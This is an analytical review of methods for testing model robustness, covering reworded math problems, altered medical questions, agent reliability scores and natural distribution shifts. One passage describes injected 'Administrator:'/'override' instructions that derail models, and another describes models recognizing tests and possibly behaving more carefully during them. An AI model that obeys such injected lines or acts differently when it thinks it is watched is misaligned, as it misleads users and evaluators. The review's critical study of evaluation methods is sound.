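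Conflicting instructions still cause trouble for all four models. At the lowest level, the added text mildly suggests a wrong approach, and at the highest it uses words such as "Administrator:" and "override". Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline. The two stronger models collapse only at the highest level, GPT-4o mini at the second and Phi-4-mini at the fourth. Counting every wrong answer as an error assumes that the model should solve the original problem, which is debatable. Developers also train models to obey some instructions over others, so a model that obeys a line labeled "Administrator" may be doing what it learned to do. That would still be a concern for anyone whose users can type such a line.

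Scores on the unanswerable problems varied with what made them unanswerable. All four models scored 92–95% when essential information was missing and 78–90% when the problem cited invented evidence. They did much worse when the problem rested on an impossible premise. The three commercial models scored only 7–8% on these problems because they carried out the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, which had the lowest ordinary accuracy, scored 47%.

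The prompt may have caused part of this failure, because it required every model to return a final numerical answer. But the same prompt did not stop the models from detecting missing information, so it can't fully explain the failure. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded these responses, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human grades.

The impossible premises also distort the overall results. Averaged over all seven kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 98% on the original problems to 65% at the fifth level, where Golsefid placed the impossible premises. o4-mini handled the most heavily reworded problems well, but someone who saw only the average might blame heavy rewording for the drop.

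### New stories and new numbers

Unlike a paraphrase, *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changes the story of a problem but keeps the numbers and the answer. For example, a plague infecting people might become a rumor spreading among them. The researchers tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 14 settings in total. They also applied the method to GSM-Symbolic and to GSM-Plus, an earlier set with eight kinds of change, including distracting sentences and altered arithmetic.

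Singh and colleagues report an average drop of about 28% in their summary, but this figure depends on how they filtered the problems. They first had three other models, including GPT-4o, try every new problem. At the strictest setting, they discarded every problem that all three had solved, which reduced one set from 685 problems to 111.

| Average drop in accuracy, in percentage points | No filter | Middle setting | Strictest setting |
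|---|---|---|---|
| New story | 2.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| New story added to GSM-Symbolic | 4.0 | 8.3 | 26.2 |
| New story added to GSM-Plus | 5.0 | 13.5 | 27.7 |

Keeping only questions that somebody has already failed makes a test harder, even if no wording changes. The original problems did not go through this filter, so the last column mixes the effect of the new story with the effect of choosing hard problems. The unfiltered column is the fairer measure. Its drops are small, but with only the story changed, they were statistically significant in 11 of the 14 settings, while plain paraphrasing produced no significant drops. GSM-Symbolic's own changes to names and numbers lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average, and the drop was significant in seven settings.

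Newer models were not always more robust. On GSM-Symbolic problems with a new story and no filter, GPT-5 lost 3.0 points at medium reasoning effort and its successor, GPT-5.1, lost 6.4.

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and changed only the numbers. In one of their problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Their program extracts the formula, 48 + 48/2, and checks that it gives the known answer, 72. It then picks new values, such as 30 friends and a fifth as many, recomputes the answer as 30 + 30/5 = 36, and edits the text to match. They started from the problems that one model, GPT-OSS, had solved, and kept those that passed a strict audit.

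On 732 changed GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Gemma 4 74.2%. Barker and colleagues report these results as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points. On two sets of shorter problems, the largest drop was 3.4 points.

But they measured every drop from 100%, although only GPT-OSS had solved all the original problems. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the full set of 2,000 problems, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems are typical of those 1,885, Gemma 4's real drop was at most about 12 points, and DeepSeek-R1's was at most about 7.

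Even the figure for GPT-OSS is too high. If a model has a 94% chance of solving each problem, and a tester keeps only the problems it solved once and asks them again unchanged, it will solve 94% of them on average, an apparent drop of six points. GPT-OSS solved 94% of the original problems, so up to about half of its 12-point drop could come from this selection. Asking it the 732 original problems a second time would have shown how much.

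These mathematics tests included none of the strongest models available in late 2026. The results show which weaknesses have shrunk across several generations of models, but not whether the newest models still compute an answer from an impossible premise.

### Other explanations for a drop

Even a correctly measured drop in score does not show that a model reasons unreliably. If the model had memorized the original problems, its first score was too high, and the lower score is the better guide to its reliability. If the changed problems are harder, both scores may be right. If the changed problems contain mistakes, the lower score is wrong. The drop may also be due to chance.

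Some evidence for memorization comes from the age of the tests. Singh and colleagues used their method to test two models on three sets of problems outside mathematics. Accuracy fell by about five points on a set from 2022, hardly changed or rose slightly on one from 2024, and rose by about three points on one from November 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen in training. However, the three sets also test different skills, and the example they print from the 2022 set contains a mistake. It asks for the period that covers a restaurant's happy hour, from 2pm to 5pm, and its dinner service, from 5pm to 10pm, but the option marked correct is "2pm to 8pm". Mistakes like this would lower the score even of a model that had memorized nothing.

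A changed problem can keep its answer and still become harder. In one pair from Singh and colleagues, a shopper with $1,100 has $11 left in the first version and 1% of her money left in the second. Both versions lead to the same sum, but the second takes an extra step and gives prices in cents and the total in dollars. More mistakes on the second version would not show that the model had failed to learn the first.

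Other changed problems have no single right answer. Singh and colleagues found a GSM-Symbolic problem in which a man catches six cod but the text gives the weight of only three. A model that responds that weights are missing would get no credit in GSM-Symbolic and full credit in Golsefid's test. Barker and colleagues accepted a problem in their strict audit in which a wedding needs "$3 place settings ($12 each to rent)", where the first dollar sign turns the number of settings into a price.

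A tester can judge whether chance explains a drop by counting changes in both directions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in words, Kutakh found 18 problems that it solved in the original version but not in the changed one, and 5 where the reverse happened. If each of these 23 problems were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. But the 1,000 pairs come from 100 templates, so they are not independent, and one bad template can strongly affect the result.

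In one template, for example, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannolis "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". That could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, so the total is either 200 or 240. On 11 changed versions, the two methods that used code failed 9 times, while reasoning in words failed twice. Kutakh takes this as evidence that models translate problems into code badly, but the code may have followed the other reading. When the model wrote a single program, 31 problems in total went from right to wrong, and this template may account for up to nine of them.

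### One problem worked through

While checking their data, Singh and colleagues found a math word problem that shows how a tester could separate these explanations. Someone has 15 liters of peach drink that is two-thirds water and spills 6 liters while pouring it into 20 liters of grape drink that is two-fifths water. The remaining 9 liters of peach drink contain 6 liters of water and the grape drink contains 8, so the mixture contains 14 liters of water.

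The changed version made the peach drink 60% water but wrongly kept 14 as the answer. The right total is 13.4, because 60% of 9 is 5.4. Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14. An automatic grader would have marked that correct and rejected 13.4.

Singh and colleagues suspect memorization, and the model's written working supports this suspicion. The model multiplied 9 liters by two-thirds, a fraction that appears nowhere in the changed version. The answer alone would be much weaker evidence because the new wording is ambiguous. In it, someone mixes the drinks "and then" spills 6 liters of peach drink, which is impossible once they are mixed. If the spill came from the mixture, the remaining water is 17 × 29/35, or about 14.1 liters. The model also tried this approach before it gave its final answer.

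In a better version, each explanation would predict a different answer. For example, the tester could set the peach drink's water content to 30% and say that the spill happened before the mixing.

| How the model gets its answer | Peach drink 60% water | Peach drink 30% water |
|---|---|---|
| Spill before mixing | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| Spill after mixing | 14.1 | 10.4 |
| Memory of the earlier answer | 14 | 14 |

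The tester would then ask the original and new versions several times each. If the model always answered 14 to the new version, memorization would be the best explanation. If it usually answered 10.7, the old wording would have been the problem. If its answers varied as much on the original as on the new version, the change of numbers would not be the cause.

### Medical questions where the answer should change

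In some medical tests, as with Golsefid's unanswerable problems, an unchanged answer is a warning sign. In 2025 a team at Microsoft Research removed the images from medical exam questions. Leading models still answered many of the questions correctly, including some that doctors had judged impossible to answer without the image. A tester who measured only stability would have given these models a good score for ignoring the missing images. The text-only model that beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark would have received a perfect score, because removing images can't change the answers of a model that never sees them.

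A model can sometimes have good grounds for a correct answer without the image, because the text may include symptoms, age and test results that make one diagnosis likely. A fair comparison would have doctors answer from the same text. If the doctors do no better than guessing and the model does much better, the model is probably using memorized questions or clues in the answer options. If the doctors do as well as the model, the questions didn't test image reading. In both cases, the original score is weak evidence that the model can read a scan.

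Suhana Bedi and colleagues, also in 2025, altered the options instead. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers" and had a clinician confirm that this was now right. All six models they tested lost accuracy, by roughly 9 to 38 percentage points, and the two models built for step-by-step reasoning lost the least. Bedi and colleagues saw the drop as a sign of pattern matching, because a model that knows why the original answer was right should be able to reject the others.

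The new format is also harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every alternative, while the original question only required it to find the best one. Adding the same option to questions where it is wrong would help separate the two effects, because a model that had only learned to avoid the phrase would do well on those questions and badly on the altered ones.

### Fifteen models as agents

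An agent that books a flight or searches the web takes many steps, and each depends on text that other programs return. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The oldest dates from March 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from spring 2026. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, running code or reading files.
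- τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings in a database. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in its choice of words, though rounding and server load can still change an answer. The agents also tried five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In further runs, the researchers made tool calls fail or changed the tools' interfaces, for example by renaming fields and switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock.

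They calculated 12 scores from these runs, all between 0 and 1.

| What the score measures | Formula |
|---|---|
| Same outcome across runs | average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Same actions across runs (two scores, for the mix and the order of actions) | 1 − average difference between two runs |
| Same cost across runs | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar measures |
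| Robustness (three scores, for faults, interfaces and rewording) | changed accuracy ÷ original accuracy, at most 1 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Discrimination | probability that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
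| Compliance | share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Harm | 1 − average severity of violations, in tasks that have any |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave out compliance and harm because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over the two years the models span, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs but not others. They chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in different orders. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

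Most models scored close to 1 for faults and interface changes, but their scores varied more for rewording. On τ-bench, most of the leading models handled rewording well, while on GAIA several lost a good deal of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline's booking system leaves few ways to misread a request, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can lead an agent to a completely different search.

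Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but not with casual wording. But the faults were milder than they sound. The program made 20% of tool calls go wrong, but in the published code it retried each one up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so only about 2% of all calls returned an error to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no error at all in about two-thirds of its tasks. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a serious outage. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in practice.

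Some rewordings also changed the difficulty of the task. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands was reworded as a question about the population of Paris, which removed most of the reasoning required. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder, so some of the differences between models could reflect difficulty rather than sensitivity to wording.

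### Why a weak agent can score well

A weak system can have a higher robustness ratio than a strong one, as with the relative scores for image classifiers and forecasting models. For example, an agent that completes 10% of tasks both before and after rewording scores 1.0, while one that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, even though it still completes about eight times as many tasks.

The ratio is also more sensitive to chance for weak agents. On 26 tasks, an agent that normally completes 4 but by chance completes 3 after a perturbation scores 0.75, while one that goes from 24 to 23 scores 0.96. Averaging over several runs reduces this problem but does not remove it. Capping the ratio at 1 hides the upward half of the chance variation, since an agent that goes from 4 tasks to 5 gets the same score as one that stays at 4.

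Accuracy can also stay the same when results on individual tasks change. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, the ratio is 1. Counting both kinds of change, as Kutakh does, would reveal this. But an agent's results can also change when the task hasn't, so a tester has to compare the number of changes after rewording with the number between two runs of the same unchanged tasks.

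The consistency score has a similar weakness. An agent that fails a task in all five runs scores (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds in three runs scores only 0.04. This is deliberate, but it means that anyone who uses the score has to check accuracy separately.

### Whether capability brings reliability

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. If one always fails the same tasks, its developers can find those tasks and route them to a person, but if the other fails at random, they can't. Rabanser and colleagues accept that these scores wouldn't matter for a perfect agent, since it would always be consistent and could correctly report full confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

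By the formula for consistency, an agent with a given accuracy is least consistent when it has the same chance of success on every task, and most consistent when it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

Measuring consistency provides a lot of information when accuracy is 70%, because consistency could then be almost anything, but very little when accuracy is 99%. The objection therefore holds for tasks that models have nearly mastered, but not for the harder tasks where people are still deciding whether to use models.

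Robustness has no such lower limit. An agent could complete 99% of tasks in their original wording and far fewer when they are reworded, and its benchmark score would not reveal this. If being capable is defined to include handling rewordings, then nobody can know how capable an agent is without testing it on them.

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, as the objection predicts, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Both benchmarks used a single program to connect each model to its tools, and a different program could change the comparison.

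### Tests that a model can recognize

Anyone who relies on these tests assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in the test, which is less certain if the model can tell the two apart. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model with this ability could behave more carefully during tests, for example because its training rewarded good test results, but the ability alone does not prove that it does.

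In the earlier example, 95% of reliable models and 10% of unreliable ones passed the test, so a pass raised the probability of reliability from 0.5 to 0.90. If half of the unreliable models recognize the test and always pass it, the share of unreliable models that pass rises to 55%, and a pass raises the probability only to 0.63. Rewording the questions would not help much, because they would still look like test questions. The tester would need tasks that the model can't distinguish from real work.

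## Tests on data that shifted naturally

A developer can test a model on data from real use that differs from its training data, such as X-rays from a second hospital, photographs from another camera or records from a later year. The developer pays experts to label the new data, then compares the model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on ordinary held-out data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution evaluation.

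Testing a model on scans from a second hospital lacks the control of a perturbation test, because the patients, machines, staff and perhaps labeling rules all differ at once. No scan has a version from each hospital, so the tester can compare accuracy between the two hospitals but can't measure stability. But the differences are ones that really occur, including some that no tester would have thought to list.

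### A second test set for ImageNet

Data can shift even when researchers try to keep them the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps that had produced the test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, the latter now known as ImageNetV2. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images than on the original test images.

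| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, method from before deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one percentage point. The drops also probably don't come from researchers tuning their models to the old test images for almost ten years. Such tuning would have inflated the latest models' scores the most, so those models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose the least. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

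Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly what they had originally. An apparently minor decision about which photographs to keep therefore changed accuracy by about ten points, and the best network's 82.9% depended partly on that decision.

### Artificial and natural robustness

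If robustness to artificial changes carried over to natural ones, developers could rely on perturbation tests, which are easier to run. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, fog and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used only unmodified images, such as photographs of objects in unusual scenes, neighboring frames of a video, and ImageNetV2. People had reviewed the labels in the natural sets, and earlier research had found that people do about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original ImageNet.

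Taori and colleagues first had to decide what counts as robust, because a weak model can look robust by having little accuracy to lose, as it did in the scores for corrupted images and for agents. They therefore drew a line through the results of 78 ordinary models and measured how far another model f lies above it:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set, and β maps acc₁ to the accuracy the line predicts on the shifted set. ρ is called effective robustness.

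A training method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also report how much each method changes accuracy on the shifted data. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary training.

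Robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Of the 204 models, 86 had been trained or designed specifically to be robust, but most of the techniques used gave no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but it helped only a little. One network trained on 11,000 categories of image was 2.1 points above the line, and another trained on a billion Instagram photographs was 1.5 points above it. A third, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below it.

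These results count directly against treating a passed corruption test as evidence of general reliability, but such tests can still be useful. Few photographs on Flickr contain heavy digital noise, so handling noise well could do little to improve a model's accuracy on them. It might help a lot in a model for a cheap night-time camera. The results also cover only models from 2020 or earlier.

### Accuracy on the line

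*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studies the line that Taori and colleagues used as a baseline. It reports that, across more than 3,000 trained models, in-distribution accuracy often predicts out-of-distribution accuracy very closely. The researchers trained many different models on the same data, measured each model's accuracy on the original and the shifted test set, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

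Before fitting a line, they convert each accuracy with the function Φ⁻¹, which appeared earlier in the smoothing certificate and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The fitted line is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line must fail somewhere on the ordinary scale. The converted scale removes that limit. On Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images, the older method and the best network both lost 0.45 standard deviations on the converted scale, although the ordinary losses of 12.5 and 2.9 points make better models look more robust. The shift affected both as if it had made every image harder by one fixed amount, and the better network lost fewer points because it had fewer images close to the border between right and wrong.

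Several of the datasets come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from practical applications. In its satellite task, a model learns to classify images from 2002 to 2013, is tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and is scored on the region of the world where it does worst. In its wildlife task, a model identifies the animal in photographs from automatic cameras. The test photographs come from cameras at locations not in the training data, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.

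R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, earlier to later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

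On CIFAR-10, models as different as nearest-neighbor classifiers and modern networks fell on the same line. Training on as little as 1% of the data or stopping early moved a model along the line but not off it. This regularity does not follow from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which only limits how far the two accuracies can differ.

A developer can therefore use ordinary held-out accuracy to choose a model, because the model with the better score will usually be better after the shift too. The ranking may not hold when scores are close. On ImageNet, the first- and fourth-ranked models scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the original test set, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. More importantly, held-out accuracy alone can help the developer decide which model to try first, but it cannot be used to predict how accurate that model will be at a new hospital. That prediction requires a and b,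 which somebody has to find by testing several models on labeled scans from that hospital.

### Where the line fails

Another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, consists of small patches of breast cancer tissue, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumor. The test patches come from a hospital not included in the training data, and they differ mainly in how the laboratory stained and scanned the tissue. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new one. Neither averaging ten training runs of each network nor first training the networks on ImageNet removed the spread, but strongly varying the training images reduced it.

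The linear relationship also did not hold for some artificial corruptions, most clearly Gaussian noise, or for a version of the wildlife data with a different split between training and test photographs. Errors in the training labels can even reverse it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to two image datasets that also contained shortcuts. It reports that models with higher in-distribution accuracy did better after the shift when few labels were wrong, but worse when many were. On satellite images, the reversal did not occur if training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels.

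### Same score, different seed

A spread like the one on Camelyon17 is what one would expect from underspecification, a problem described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores and nothing in the procedure determines which one the developer gets. The paper's models differed in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

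An invented example shows how a seed can matter so much. At the training hospital, every tumor patch has crowded cells (c = +1) and a dark stain (s = +1), and every healthy patch has neither (c = s = −1). A model adds up a·c + b·s and reports a tumor if the total is positive. Any positive weights a and b classify every held-out patch correctly, so all such models get the same held-out score, and which weight ends up larger may depend on the starting weights. At a second hospital, crowded cells still indicate tumors but staining is random. A model is still always right there if a is larger than b, but if b is larger, its answer depends only on the stain and is right half the time.

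It follows that a good result at a second hospital belongs to one set of weights and not to the recipe that produced them. If the developer retrains the model next year with the same code and data, the new version needs its own test. (In Miller and colleagues' experiment the type of network varied as well as the seed, so seeds alone may not account for the whole spread.)

Developers can also use underspecification to detect errors without labels. They can train several versions of a model with different seeds and run them on unlabeled scans from the new hospital. Wherever two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so their two error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. Versions with 95% and 50% accuracy would disagree on at least 45% of the patches, and from that disagreement alone the developer would know that their average error rate is at least 22.5%. Agreement is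 much weaker evidence, because every seed may lead to the same shortcut, which would be another case of Wimsatt's pseudo-robustness.

### Whether the line shows that shortcuts are rare

A model that relies on a shortcut should gain accuracy on the training distribution and lose it elsewhere. If many models relied on shortcuts, those with higher in-distribution accuracy would often have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers mostly find that the two rise together, so one could conclude that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

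Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reject this conclusion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most of the popular benchmarks can't reveal shortcuts because the shortcuts still work in the shifted data. In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. state that the link between a shortcut and the label has to reverse, or weaken enough, in the new data for a test to reveal the shortcut.

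Three hypothetical models that identify animals in photographs illustrate the condition. Each model bases its answer on the background in some share of photographs and on the animal itself in the rest. Answers based on the animal are right 80% of the time everywhere. Answers based on the background are right 90% of the time in the training distribution, 85% in a first new dataset and 50% in a second.

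| Share answered from the background | Training distribution | First new dataset | Second new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 65% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 50% |

On the first new dataset, the three models' results lie on a rising line, and the model that uses no information from the animal does best. Only the second dataset reveals this flaw. Both datasets are out-of-distribution, so a developer who tested only on the first would be reassured and choose the wrong model.

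Salaudeen and colleagues proved that when a shift meets their condition, the strong positive correlation disappears. They audited the leading datasets and found that most still show the correlation, so by their criterion these are unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts. They suggest looking for better tests in events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

Calling these benchmarks "misspecified" is fair if they are meant to detect shortcuts. If they are meant to estimate accuracy at the next hospital or in the next year, a dataset in which the shortcut still works may be representative. Miller and colleagues' result then supports using ordinary accuracy to rank models for shifts like those already studied, while Salaudeen and colleagues' result explains why we should not rely on that ranking for a shift in which the shortcut fails. The two results are compatible.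 How often shortcuts fail in practice is still an open question, and a collection of benchmarks assembled for convenience can't settle it.

An average can also hide such failures within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. For example, if a new model gains 10 points of accuracy on 40% of patients and loses 4 points on the other 60%, its average rises by 1.6 points even though it is worse for most patients.

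MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to data from another, and looked for examples that the most accurate models got wrong. The researchers separated out the examples that were simply hard to classify. For chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data.

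A search through thousands of examples for exceptions to a pattern will find some by chance. The groups it finds often have a recognizable trait in common, as the patients with pleural conditions do, which suggests that chance doesn't explain all the exceptions. A hospital should still check such a finding on patients who were not included in the search before acting on it.

### Covid X-rays from two pairs of sources

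In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In their training data, the images of Covid patients came from one source and the images of everyone else from another. This made shortcuts almost inevitable, because any difference between the sources, even one with no medical meaning, predicted the disease perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this setup. Their Dataset I combined 112,120 Covid-free X-rays from the NIH with 408 images from an existing online collection drawn from scientific papers and websites. They built Dataset II to be a fairer case, with both parts from the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 96,270 Covid-free X-rays from one hospital with 1,596 images of Covid patients from several hospitals. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on the other dataset.

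| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network kept about half of its advantage over guessing and the second kept about 40%. Collecting both kinds of image in one region had not helped. A news article from the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, states that accuracy fell by half, which is not the same as losing half of the advantage over guessing.

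As ImageNetV2 shows, a drop in accuracy does not prove that a model uses shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler models did not transfer better, so network size did not explain the drop. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. Many of the images in the online collection came from published papers and probably showed visible signs of Covid, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. The performance gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of Covid.

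They then looked for the features the networks used. They first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left/right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges and the diaphragm. They also trained another network to turn Covid-free X-rays into images that looked like Covid X-rays, and the reverse. This network changed how clear the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders.

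Edits to the images confirmed that these features affected the network's predictions. In one Covid-free X-ray, replacing the marker with one from a Covid image raised the estimated probability of Covid from about one in a million to about one half. In another, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in Covid images, raised it from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. Each result comes from a single image, but moving random patches to the same corners had much less effect.

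Other shortcuts besides cues to the patient's sex could also have worked on both datasets. In both, networks could recognize the direction of the X-ray beam, and patient position differed between Covid and Covid-free images. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that testing on outside data is not enough on its own, and that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of Covid. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is a rough judgment because an AUC doesn't divide neatly into a part for each feature.

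Later work suggests that careful collection can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that each detect one kind of shortcut. These models could separate Covid from Covid-free images by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was the Valencia Covid collection from DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset II. This fits the idea that the shortcuts came from joining separate sources, though a dataset without these two shortcuts could still contain others.

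### What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on the internet

All of these studies assume that someone knows what data the model was trained on. A photograph from outside ImageNet is new in a clear sense to a network trained only on ImageNet, but when a model was trained on a large part of the internet, testers often can't tell whether the training data included a test image or thousands like it.

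Scores on old benchmarks are hard to interpret. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent models score close to the maximum on tests from the ImageNet era. The models may have become better at handling unfamiliar images, or they may have met the same distortions on the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises a similar doubt about CLIP, which does well on standard tests of shifts between types of image without being trained specifically for them. The paper also found that the supposedly different types of image in these tests were not well separated, so high scores might reflect easy tests, training data that included the test images, or both.

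Li and colleagues responded by inventing six kinds of distortion that should be rare even on the web. These were hard for the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. This is strong evidence that large models can cope with some changes they have not seen. However, these changes were artificial, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes carried over poorly to natural ones. The more certain testers are that an image is unlike anything on the internet, the less likely it is to resemble what users will submit.

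Other benchmarks use a model to pick out the unfamiliar images. *OODBench* (2026) uses a scoring model to help divide its images and finds that all the vision-language models it tested do significantly worse on the harder out-of-distribution part. This kind of selection can pick images that are difficult rather than unfamiliar. ImageNet-A, one of the datasets in Taori and colleagues' study, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to guessing on it, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with accuracy. Much of this pattern came from how the creators had chosen the photographs.

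*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage of training, because modern models are trained in several stages, each with its own data. An input x is out-of-distribution for stage k if its probability under that stage's data is below a chosen threshold, pₖ(x) < τₖ. For example, a tax form in an obscure format might be common in the web text of the first stage but absent from the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. The model might then be able to read the form without having been trained to answer questions about it. This definition is clearer than a single yes or no, but outsiders usually can't apply it to the first stage because companies rarely disclose that stage's data.

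With language models, other things besides the input can shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the goals of the interaction, how it proceeds and even the scoring rule as parts of the distribution. A model that does well on single exam questions may face unfamiliar conditions when a user argues with it for an hour, even if every sentence is ordinary English.

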